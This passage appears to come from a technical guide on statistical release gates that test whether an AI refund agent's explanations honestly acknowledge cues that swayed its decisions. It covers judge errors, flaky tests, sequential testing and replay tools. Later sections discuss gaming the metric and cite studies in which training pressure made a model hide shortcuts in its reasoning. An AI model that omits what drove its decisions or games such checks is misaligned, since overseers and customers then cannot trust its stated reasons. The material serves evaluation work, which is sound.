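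A non-inferiority test needs a similar number, about 790 influenced cases per version, to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. Langfuse recommends only tens to low hundreds of test items for a gate that runs on every change. A gate of that size can catch a large drop in faithfulness but not a gradual decline.

Pairing the cases can reduce the number. Zhang and colleagues evaluate both versions on the same examples, because a case that is hard for one version is often hard for the other, so the difference varies less than the separate scores. For paired cases, the formula becomes:

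n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (share of cases where the versions differ − fall²) ÷ fall²

If the new version loses the acknowledgement in 10% of cases and gains it in 5%, the versions differ in 15% of cases and the acknowledgement rate falls by five points. The team then needs about 365 cases instead of 860. However, a case counts as a pair only if the cue influenced both versions, so the team will have to discard some.

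### Correcting for the judge's errors

The calculations so far treat the judge as perfect. When its error rates are known, the team can estimate the true acknowledgement rate with a correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt from medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

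Sensitivity is the share of explanations admitting the cue that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of explanations omitting it that the judge fails. The refund team's check flagged 88% of false explanations and 7% of true ones in validation, so its specificity is 0.88 and its sensitivity is 0.93. If it passes 160 out of 200 explanations, the corrected rate is:

(0.80 + 0.88 − 1) ÷ (0.93 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.68 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 84%

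This judge makes a good agent look slightly worse than it is. Below a true rate of about 63%, the bias reverses, because the judge wrongly passes more explanations than it wrongly fails. The correction matters most for a fixed floor. If the team wants a true rate of at least 80%, it should set the observed floor at 76.8%.

Correcting the score widens its 95% interval. For 160 out of 200, the interval is 74% to 85% before correction and about 76% to 92% after, because the team estimated the judge's error rates from only 400 explanations. The judge's errors also make a real drop look smaller. A drop from 80% to 75% appears as a drop from 76.8% to 72.8%, so detecting it takes about 1,420 influenced cases per version instead of 860.

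The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on both versions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on public versions of a coding agent, where running the code shows which solutions work. The judges accepted failed solutions more often when the agent was more capable. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one raised the average error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

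Li's judges rated code, not explanations, but the same problem could easily affect a faithfulness gate. Suppose a new refund agent writes more persuasively, and the judge now misses 20% of omissions instead of 12%. If the true rate falls from 80% to 75%, the old correction gives 77.5%, which shows only half of the drop.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises teams not to use the same error rates for different models without justification, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. Li recommends having people label both versions' outputs on the same tasks. With 80 labeled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, so nearly all the information came from the labels. When the refund team changes models, it should budget for people to read a sample of explanations from each version.

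### Weighing false blocks against false passes

How often a block is right depends on how many versions really get worse, as well as on the gate. Suppose 10% of versions regress, and the gate catches 70% of those but also blocks 15% of the others. Out of 100 versions, it blocks 7 of the 10 that regressed and 13.5 of the 90 that did not:

share of blocks that are right = 7 ÷ (7 + 13.5) ≈ 34%

About two in three blocks are false, and developers who keep finding nothing wrong will soon ignore the gate. If regressions were more common, affecting 30% of versions, as might happen when the team changes models, two-thirds of the same gate's blocks would be right.

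A gate that is usually wrong when it blocks can still be worth having. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which concerns filtering harmful documents out of search results, gives a rule that also suits releases:

block if the probability of harm ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + cost of a false pass ÷ cost of a false block)

If a false pass does as much harm as a false block, the team should block only when a regression is at least 50% likely. If a false pass does ten times as much harm, a probability of 9% is enough. At 34%, the team should block if a false pass does at least about twice as much harm as a false block.

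The team can choose between thresholds in the same way. Suppose a more lenient threshold catches only 50% of regressions but blocks just 5% of good versions. Over 100 versions, the strict threshold produces 3 false passes and 13.5 false blocks, and the lenient one produces 5 false passes and 4.5 false blocks. The strict threshold is cheaper only if a false pass costs more than 4.5 times as much as a false block. If a false block costs $1,500 in staff time and a false pass costs $6,000 in wrong refunds, the total is $38,250 for the strict threshold and $36,750 for the lenient one.

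These figures are rough, but a threshold chosen without them still implies a judgment about how bad a wrong action is compared with a review. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the example of choosing the threshold that maximizes F1, a common accuracy score that takes no account of how bad each error is. In one test, that threshold let a system act without review on 97.2% of the items it reported. If a wrong action were ten times as bad as a review, the system should have acted without review only when its confidence was at least 90%.

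### Separate thresholds for high-stakes decisions

The harm from errors also differs between decisions. Misreporting the reason for a $2,000 refund does more harm than doing so for a $20 one, so the refund team should hold large refunds to a stricter standard. The financial agents that De Jesus describes must meet a separate threshold for each property. The agent that analyzes company filings needs 85% for accuracy, 80% for groundedness, 90% for correct tool use and 100% for compliance, which means avoiding phrases such as "guaranteed returns".

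How strict a 100% threshold is depends on the number of test cases. The compliance test for the agent that drafts client updates has ten briefs, seven of which encourage prohibited language. An agent that used such language in response to a quarter of such briefs would still pass all seven in 13% of runs. To show with 95% confidence that the refund agent acknowledges the cue in at least 95% of large refunds, the team needs 59 influenced cases with no omissions, or 299 to show that it does so in at least 99%.

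Large refunds are rare, so a random sample will not contain enough of them. If 40 of the 200 influenced cases are large refunds and the agent acknowledges the cue in 36, the 95% interval for its acknowledgment rate on large refunds runs from 77% to 96%. The team should add more large refunds to the test set and report their acknowledgment rate separately, so the added cases do not distort the overall rate.

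Every additional threshold is another chance for a false alarm. If each one wrongly blocks 5% of good versions and the errors are independent, six thresholds block 26% of good versions and twenty block 64%. In practice the errors are often correlated, because a version that narrowly fails one test tends to fail similar ones. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models tests that each fail 5% of good versions and miss 30% of bad ones. When a version had to pass all twenty tests, 56% of good versions passed with a moderate correlation of 0.3, compared with 36% if the tests were independent. But correlation also makes the tests less useful together, because when one test misses a fault, the rest are likely to miss it too.

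Requiring stronger evidence before blocking a release reduces false alarms but lets more regressions through. With six thresholds, the refund team could keep the total false-alarm rate at about 5% by limiting each threshold's rate to 0.8%. It would then need about 1,460 influenced cases per threshold, instead of 860, to detect a five-point fall. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the no-detected-harm rule adjusted for the number of groups in this way, and its rate of harmful releases rose from 92.7% with one group to 99.7% with 32.

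A non-inferiority rule needs no such adjustment to limit false passes, because a bad version can get through only by passing a test it should fail. But the rule can still reject good versions. If an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six.

Pollanen considers letting a version fail a few tests, which keeps more good versions, but warns against this where each requirement is mandatory. The refund team can't let a good score on small refunds make up for a bad one on large refunds. It would do better to block a release based only on the log check, the overall acknowledgement rate and the rate for large refunds. It can still show the rate for each cue to the release reviewer.

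## Handling results that change from run to run

An unchanged agent can fail a release gate on one run and pass it on the next. Software engineers call a test with such inconsistent results flaky. Huo and colleagues point out that when a flaky test fails, a developer may not know whether the cause is a real defect, chance in the model's output, something in the environment, or a mixture of these. Developers will make up their own rules for handling these failures if the team has none, so the team needs to set them before the gate starts blocking releases.

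### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation between runs is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical replies.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that hosted models' replies to identical requests still vary at temperature zero. Suiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, describes one of the company's tests, in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

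Results vary because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order. According to a passage of the post quoted on developer Simon Willison's blog, the main reason for the variation is that batch size changes with the load on the server. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect by running each text twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always agreed. In the batch, a small Qwen model changed its top choice at 62 of 32,640 steps, and its two best tokens were nearly tied at each of those 62.

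That is only 0.19% of steps, but one changed token can alter everything after it. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the solo and batched runs. A training method that widens the gap between the top two tokens cut this to 38.1% but somewhat reduced accuracy. For the refund agent, near ties are most likely on borderline requests, which are also the ones a planted cue is most likely to sway.

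These small differences can grow over an agent's many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 500 programming tasks ten times on each of 12 set-ups. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in success rate. At temperature zero, one set-up still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and one agent averaged 20.4% instead of 31.4%. A team that tests at temperature zero to get steadier scores may therefore misjudge an agent that it ships at a different temperature.

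Tools and data change too. Suppose a test case concerns a kettle that arrived 12 days ago. If the team reruns the case a month later and the agent reads the real date, the kettle arrived 42 days ago and the 30-day rule no longer covers it.

A language model judge adds its own variation, because it may pass an explanation once and fail the same explanation the next time. Bhardwaj recommends checking with code where possible and averaging several verdicts otherwise.

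A provider can update a model without telling its customers. Bhardwaj gives the hypothetical case of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday. If an update arrives during a test, the score mixes results from two versions of the agent.

### Telling the sources apart

To find the source, the team holds everything else still and repeats the test.

| Suspected source | What the team does | Sign that the suspicion is right |
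|---|---|---|
| Judge | Scores the same stored explanations several times | Verdicts change although the text does not |
| Tools and data | Reruns the agent with recorded tool results and a fixed date | Scores vary less |
| Sampling | Reruns at temperature zero, if the provider allows it | Scores vary less |
| Numerical differences | Runs the same input alone twice, then in a batch, at temperature zero | The solo runs agree and the batched run differs |
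| Provider update | Runs the current release again beside the new version | The current release's score has moved too |

The judge is the cheapest to test. Scoring 200 stored explanations five times costs about $5 at Young's price of half a cent each.

Numerical differences are harder to detect because they appear only under some conditions. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching made no difference to texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, it shifted the scores at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in batches of 32. A team that checked only one length could wrongly conclude that its model is perfectly repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of graphics processors also affect the output, and that 32-bit arithmetic removes most of the variation. A team that rents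 its model can't choose any of these, so it has to measure the variation and allow for it.

The most useful control for a release decision is the current release. If its score falls along with the new version's, reverting the latest change will not restore the score.

### What flaky tests do to developers

Flaky tests are a serious problem even in ordinary software, which has much less randomness than an agent. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the switches from pass to fail involved a flaky test. An average project had about 1,000 tests that all had to pass before a release, so about 15 would fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

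Developers learn to ignore failures from flaky tests, including those caused by real bugs. Micco compares this to airline pilots who ignored a cockpit alarm. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study of Firefox in which user crash reports rose dramatically when developers ignored flaky test failures.

The usual remedy is to run the test again. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a study of Travis CI, a service that builds and tests code, in which developers manually restarted more than 56,000 builds, and nearly half then succeeded. It also cites an estimate that flaky tests take up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time.

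Some pipelines rerun failed tests automatically. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, does so up to five times, and a single pass keeps the test from blocking the build. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,000 Chromium builds and found that tests with a record of flakiness had revealed more than a third of the real regressions. The paper also evaluated software that predicts which tests are flaky. The software's predictions were 99.2% precise, but a team that dismissed every failure it flagged would have missed about 76% of the regressions. Flaky failures vastly outnumber real ones, so a small share of wrong labels can include most of the real faults.

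### Rerunning until the agent passes

A faithfulness gate can be far flakier than Google's tests. If the gate requires at least 160 acknowledgements in 200 influenced cases, an unchanged refund agent whose true acknowledgement rate is 80% fails about 46% of its builds by chance. Developers will ask for reruns, but each rerun also gives a worse agent another chance to pass.

| Runs allowed | Unchanged agent (80%) blocked | Agent that has fallen to 75% ships |
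|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 16% |
| 6, as at Chromium | 1% | 30% |

The worse agent passes a single run about 5.8% of the time. If the runs are independent, the probability that it ships within three runs is 1 − 0.942³, or about 16%.

Rerunning the check does harm only because the team discards the failed runs. If the team combined the results of all three runs and required 480 acknowledgements in 600 cases, the agent that acknowledges 75% of the time would pass less than 1% of the time. The unchanged agent would still fail nearly half the time, so the floor also needs a margin.

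Red Hat always counts all eight runs of a query instead of picking the best one. With its example threshold of 85%, the agent must choose the right tools in at least seven runs. Red Hat warns in its guide that false failures can occasionally occur near the threshold, and advises loosening the threshold if they exceed roughly 5%. With only eight runs, false failures will exceed that limit unless the agent is very reliable. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time would fail about 19% of tests, and it would have to be right about 95% of the time to reduce that to roughly 5%.

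### Why repeats can't replace cases

If single runs are unreliable, it is tempting to run the same 200 cases many times and average the results. This removes only some of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a test result into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might be easier or harder. For a test with N cases, each run K times, the variance of the average score is:

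variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance ÷ K) ÷ N

Repeats increase K, which shrinks only the prediction variance. More cases increase N, which shrinks both.

Suppose the refund agent acknowledges the cue every time in half of its influenced cases and 60% of the time in the other half. Its average rate is 80%. The case rates lie 0.2 above or below that average, so the data variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The prediction variance is 0 in the first half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the second, which averages to 0.12. The square root of the formula gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate.

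| Test | Total results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, once each | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 200 cases, ten times each | 2,000 | 1.6 points |
| 200 cases, unlimited repeats | Unlimited | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 cases, once each | 2,000 | 0.9 points |

Running each test case ten times produces as many results as running 2,000 separate cases once, but leaves almost twice the error. More repeats can't reduce the error below 1.4 points, because they don't measure how the agent handles requests outside the test set.

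Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two similar versions on the same cases. Pairing the cases cancels much of the data variance, and Wang found that prediction variance usually made up most of the rest. When Wang compared two models' overall scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Repeated runs are also useful for the short list of large refunds, where results must not get worse.

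### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A team can save runs by checking results as they arrive, but stopping as soon as the score looks good is another way of picking a lucky moment. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, sets the stopping points in advance.

The refund team begins by choosing an acceptable rate, 80%, and an unacceptable one, 70%. It also chooses its error rates. Here it accepts a 5% chance of blocking an agent at 80% and a 20% chance of passing one at 70%. These determine two boundaries, where ln is the natural logarithm:

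pass boundary = ln(false-pass rate ÷ (1 − false-block rate)) = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −1.56

fail boundary = ln((1 − false-pass rate) ÷ false-block rate) = ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.77

The team then runs influenced cases in random order and keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each case adds the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at 70% than at 80%:

- If the explanation acknowledges the cue, add ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) ≈ −0.13.
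- If it omits the cue, add ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) ≈ +0.41.

The version passes if the total drops to −1.56 and fails if it rises to 2.77. Between the two, testing continues. One run might go like this:

| Cases so far | Acknowledged | Omitted | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.13 | Continue |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | Continue |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.28 | Continue |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.56 | Continue |
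| 40 | 26 | 14 | 2.20 | Continue |
| 46 | 29 | 17 | 3.02 | Fail |

A better version might pass after 28 cases, with 24 acknowledgements and 4 omissions. Twelve acknowledgements in a row would be enough.

The team also needs a limit, say 200 cases. If the total is still between the boundaries at that point, the verdict is inconclusive, which does not count as a pass because the test has not shown that the version is good enough.

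By Wald's formulas, the sequential test needs an average of about 52 cases for an agent at 80% and 68 for one at 70%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 109. Each influenced case costs $3.60 (eight runs at 45 cents each), so testing an unchanged agent costs about $190 on average, compared with about $390 for the fixed-size test.

Small drops are still hard to detect, even with the savings. An agent at 75% would pass this test nearly two times in three. To separate 80% from 75%, the sequential test needs an average of about 190 cases for an unchanged agent and 260 for a worse one. Both tests treat 80% as a known standard, so a team that also has to measure the current release's rate needs more cases.

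Stopping early can also leave important groups almost untested. If one influenced case in five is a large refund, 52 cases include only about ten, so large refunds need their own sequence. The method also assumes that cases fail independently. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of the flaky tests in 24 Java projects failed in clusters, averaging 13.5 tests, with shared causes. If the policy tool stops working for a minute, several refund cases in a row could fail and push the total over the boundary.

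### What AgentAssay offers

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, an open-source testing tool for agents, builds the SPRT and the three verdicts into a release gate. The gate deploys a version if it passes every scenario and the tests cover enough of the agent's behavior. It blocks a version that fails any scenario and sends inconclusive results to a person. The tool reports these outcomes to the pipeline as exit codes 0 (pass), 1 (fail) and 2 (inconclusive). Pipelines normally treat any code other than 0 as a failure, so they will block every inconclusive version unless the team configures them to handle code 2 separately.

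Bhardwaj tested the tool in 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, at a total cost of $227. In a subset of trials comparing ways to save money, a regression check with a fixed 100 trials cost an average of $0.29. The SPRT stopped after 22 trials and cost $0.06, a saving of 78%.

That saving is close to the best possible case. The agents passed every trial, so the running total moved straight to the pass boundary and stopped at the same point each time. For an agent that acknowledges the cue 80% of the time, the total would move back and forth and usually take more trials to reach a boundary. One of Bhardwaj's examples is also too optimistic, because it gives an average of 34 trials for recognizing an agent that has fallen from 90% to 80%, while his formula gives about 54.

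AgentAssay can also compare behavioral fingerprints. It summarizes each run in 14 numbers, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was, and tests whether the averages have shifted between versions. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected behavioral changes 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the paper), while pass rates never did. But he had not yet deliberately made any of the agents worse, so the result doesn't show whether fingerprints catch harmful changes. For the refund team, a fingerprint would react to shorter explanations but could miss one that stopped mentioning the customer note.

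The claimed saving of 100% comes from analyzing old recordings instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that old recordings can't reveal a regression in a new version, which has no recordings yet. A team can still use stored results from the old version as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs, but it then loses the side-by-side comparison that would expose a provider update.

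AgentAssay's rule for comparing versions can also miss real regressions. It counts a drop as a regression only if it is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. When the true drop equals that minimum, the measured drop falls below it about half the time, so the rule misses about half of these regressions no matter how many cases the team runs, despite a stated guarantee of better detection. A team that wants to catch ten-point drops should set the minimum well below ten points.

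### Replaying recorded runs

A team can remove some of the variation, rather than average over it, by replaying a recorded run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and choice of next step in an agent's run, since these are the points where a rerun could diverge. In a full replay, each point returns its recorded output, so the run comes out the same every time. In a cut-point replay, the team runs chosen points live with new code and takes the rest from the recording.

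In one of Chronicle's six test incidents, the model took a refund amount from the order number. The fix caps the refund amount. To test it, Chronicle replays the model's original request for the oversized refund and runs the new refund tool live. The test fails on the old tool, passes on the fixed one, and still passes after harmless edits. If the tool's response were also replayed from the recording, the test would return the oversized refund whether or not the cap existed.

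Chronicle gave the right verdict on all six incidents, and 20 full replays were identical. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools. The cut-point tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that took everything from the recording caught none. But Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would find in a real agent.

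For a hint test, the refund team can replay the order record, the photo and the policy while the model runs live, so that changes in the data don't affect the score. This works only if the agent makes the same tool calls in the same sequence as before. If the agent looks up the policy twice instead of once, Chronicle reports an error. If it looks up two orders in the opposite sequence, the number of calls still matches, and each lookup could return the other order's record.

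Replaying a recorded response or using a canned one would make the test useless, because the new model would never run and the score couldn't change. The hint test also requires finding out what the agent would have decided without the note, but a recorded response stays the same when the team edits the request. Asking the new model to explain the recorded decision wouldn't help, because it didn't make that decision.

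Recordings are still useful for checks that don't depend on a new decision. The team can use stored explanations to measure how consistent the judge is, or to test a new version of the code that compares the agent's claims with its tool log.

### A rerun and quarantine policy

The refund team should write its rules before it sees any results. It reruns a case automatically only when the run broke, such as when a tool timed out. It logs these reruns for both versions, since a new version that breaks more often has a real fault. It also looks for failures that raise no error. For example, if the customer note fails to load, the decision won't change, and the hint test will drop the case as uninfluenced.

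A low score is not a reason to rerun a completed test. The sequential test's stopping rule determines when testing ends, and every valid result counts. The agent is released if it passes and blocked if it fails. An inconclusive result goes to a named reviewer, who can approve the release, reject it or authorize more cases under a new limit set in advance.

When a new version fails the check, the team runs the current release on the same day with the same judge and recorded data. If the current release fails too, the provider, the judge or the test environment has probably changed. The team then suspends the verdict and investigates, and a person reads the explanations for large refunds before the new version ships.

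Some checks will be too unreliable to block a release. At Google, a tool quarantines such tests so they no longer hold up releases, and files a bug for developers to fix. The refund team can find unreliable checks by running them on an unchanged release every night. If a check fails on at least four of 20 nights, the team quarantines it. A check with a true false-failure rate of 5% would be quarantined only about 2% of the time. At $190 a night, the 20 runs cost about $3,800.

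Micco warns that quarantine can hide real bugs, and the Chromium results suggest the same. A quarantined check should therefore keep running and reporting, with an owner and a deadline. It can block releases again once the team has fixed the cause and the check has failed at most once in 20 more nights. A check that still failed 20% of the time would have about a 7% chance of meeting that standard.

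The team should not quarantine individual cases just because their results vary. In the earlier example, the agent acknowledged the cue every time in half of the cases and 60% of the time in the rest. Removing the unstable half would raise its score from 80% to 100% even though the agent had not changed.

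## Keeping teams from tuning to the gate

Developers can raise a faithfulness score without making the agent's decisions depend any more on its stated reasons. Besides dropping unstable test cases, they can add a line to the prompt, try many prompts and keep the one that happens to score highest, or train the model on the score. They can do this without bad intent, since a developer whose release is stuck at 78% will try whatever gets it to 80%.

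### A prompt line that credits every cue

Suppose the refund team adds this line to the agent's prompt: "Always say how the customer's history affected your decision." The agent then credits the customer note in nearly every explanation, and its acknowledgement rate rises from 80% to 98%. The hint test can't detect this because it counts only cases where the note influenced the decision.

The team needs a control set of cases in which the note was present but had no effect, and the hint test already produces them. If the team plants the note in 800 requests and it changes 200 decisions, the other 600 can serve as controls.

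| | Before the new line | After the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced cases in which the agent credits the note | 160 of 200 (80%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| Control cases in which the agent credits the note | 30 of 600 (5%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Share of credited notes that really changed the decision | 84% | 27% |

Before the change, staff who read that the note mattered could usually believe it. Afterwards, they learn almost nothing from that claim, because the note changes 25% of decisions anyway.

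Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a score that falls when a model credits cues that had no effect. In the refund team's terms, it is:

G-mean = √(acknowledgement rate × (1 − false-acknowledgement rate))

The false-acknowledgement rate is the share of control cases in which the explanation cites the cue as a reason. The new prompt line lowers the refund agent's G-mean from 0.87 to 0.31.

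The agent has already written the 600 control explanations, so the team pays only about $3 to judge them. But a single pair of runs with the same result is weak evidence that the note had no effect, because the note might have made approval more likely without changing the result that time. The safest controls are therefore requests that the policy clearly settles, such as one about a parcel that never arrived.

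Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested a similar instruction on 11 models. The models mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of replies to an ordinary prompt, and in every reply when a line in the prompt told them to look for hints and state what they saw. But the same line also led them to report hints in 68.2% of replies to questions that contained none. That figure may be too high, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a reply that correctly said there were no hints would have counted as a false report.

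The instruction also seemed to make the models easier to sway. In another experiment, they chose the wrong answer the hint suggested in 53.2% of cases with the instruction and 29.5% with the ordinary prompt, although the questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. A refund agent told to discuss the customer's history might likewise grant more refunds because of that history. The team should therefore track how often the note changes the agent's decisions as well as how often its explanations acknowledge this.

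Some instructions really do improve explanations. When Hase and Potts described their test to a large Qwen model in its prompt, the model's G-mean rose by 11 points. The refund team could try the instruction "Mention the customer note only if you would have decided differently without it" and keep it if false acknowledgements stay rare.

### The luckiest of twenty prompts

Suppose developers write 20 versions of the prompt that differ only in wording, and the agent's true acknowledgement rate is 80% with all of them. On 200 influenced cases, each score varies by chance with a standard error of 2.8 points. The developers keep the version with the highest score.

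expected gain from luck = c × standard error

The factor c grows with the number of prompts. It is 1.16 for 5 prompts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, if the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution.

| Prompts tried | Gain from luck with 200 cases | Gain from luck with 860 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |

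The best of the 20 prompts will score about 85%, which looks like a five-point improvement. On new cases the score will fall back to about 80%, and the team may then wrongly conclude that the next release caused a regression.

If all 20 prompts run on the same cases, their errors are not fully independent. An unusually easy set of cases raises every score, so it doesn't help any one prompt win. In the earlier example, where half of the cases are stable, luck would still add about 4.6 points.

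Picking the best score can also hide a real decline. If a model update has lowered the true rate to 75%, a single prompt has about a 6% chance of reaching 160 out of 200. With 20 prompts, the chance that at least one reaches 160 is about 70%. A rule against rerunning completed tests doesn't prevent this, because each new prompt counts as a new version.

Developers can safely compare as many prompts as they like on their own development cases, as long as the gate then tests the winner once on cases that weren't used to choose it.

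### Training on the score

A team that runs an open-weight model can also train it on the gate's metric. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their FaithMATE framework to test how such training affects other metrics. They had three small open models write several chains of thought for each question and scored each chain with one metric. They then trained each model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Finally, they measured the trained models with metrics not used in training.

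Four of the metrics were based on common ways of altering written reasoning: truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrase and filler. Training on one of them raised another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no effect on the other metrics, about 36 of 72 would rise by chance, so the gains carried over only somewhat more often than chance.

Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two metrics may conflict. A model scores well on inserted mistakes if it changes its answer when the content of its reasoning changes, and well on paraphrase if it keeps its answer when only the wording changes. A faithful model should do both, but training on the first may produce a model that changes its answer after any edit.

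When Sun and colleagues merged a Llama model trained on truncation with one trained on filler, the scores for truncation, filler and inserted mistakes all more than doubled, while the paraphrase score got slightly worse. A team whose gate used any of the first three scores would have seen a large improvement and could easily have missed the decline in the fourth.

Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend so much on the judge, but Hase and Potts trained models on them directly. In their method, a second model reads the first model's reasoning on a question with a cue and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, a copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training favors the rewritten text. This raised the G-mean by about 35 points. On one dataset, the second model detected 87% of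 influenced cases, up from 12%. False alarms were below 3%, so the trained model had not learned to credit every cue.

The improvement was much smaller outside hint tests. When Hase and Potts trained models on more general edits to questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the second model's predictions became only 2 points more accurate. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from answers that were easier to guess without the reasoning. Training on one kind of test did not improve results on the other. Training on cues against an answer raised the G-mean only from 0.53 to 0.57, while training on cues that favor an answer raised it from 0.34 to 0.72.

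Such training can change the decisions as well as the explanations. Hase and Potts gave extra weight to cases in which the reasoning corrected a wrong prediction. In most of these cases, the model had followed the cue. They warn that weighting these cases too heavily can make models follow cues more often. A refund agent trained this way might base more refund decisions on the customer note and still have an excellent acknowledgement rate.

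Stated reasons can also become more accurate without becoming more faithful. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One version earned a bonus if its decision changed when the researchers cut its reasoning short. The reason it gave for speaking, such as correcting a factual error, matched the conversation's label 47.4% of the time, up from 37.8% before training. But the label records what the conversation needed, and the model may have spoken up for some other reason. Mendi and Bent found no evidence that the explanations had become more faithful, and the model's decisions did not depend more on its reasoning, even though the bonus rewarded that.

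They suspect that the bonus rewarded the wrong thing. Replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than only cutting it. The model was therefore reacting largely to the loss of its usual format, and a model could earn the bonus if its decisions depended on having some text first, whatever the text said. They also repeated one kind of training from three different random starts, and the results varied more between those runs than between training with and without the bonus. A team that trains each version only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better method.

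Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. As a result, the model left a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned.

### When training helps

Training can still make explanations more faithful, and some gains carry over to tests not used in training. The most reliable target in Sun and colleagues' experiments was a metric that measures whether the model's answer changes after it is made to forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step. Training on this metric improved results on metrics that alter the reasoning or compare influential words in 47 of 55 comparisons. However, a team needs the model's weights to use it.

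Hase and Potts's training also improved results beyond its own examples. A large Qwen model's G-mean rose from 0.35 to 0.70 on cues that weren't in its training, and a smaller model trained on one set of exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that most people would call it unacceptable, then disclosed that it was following the user's view by writing, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

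Karvonen and colleagues got broader results by training on experiments their CHIVE pipeline produced. They showed a model its own earlier response and asked it to say, yes or no, whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed that response. After training, models answered better on unseen investigations, on prompts from a new source, and on hint tests, which were not part of the training. But training models to write open-ended explanations of their behavior, the kind in the refund agent's reason field, gave weaker, mixed results.

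A different approach avoids judging explanations at all. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about what the model does next. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for each pair is:

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that output after all the chains)] ÷ length of the output

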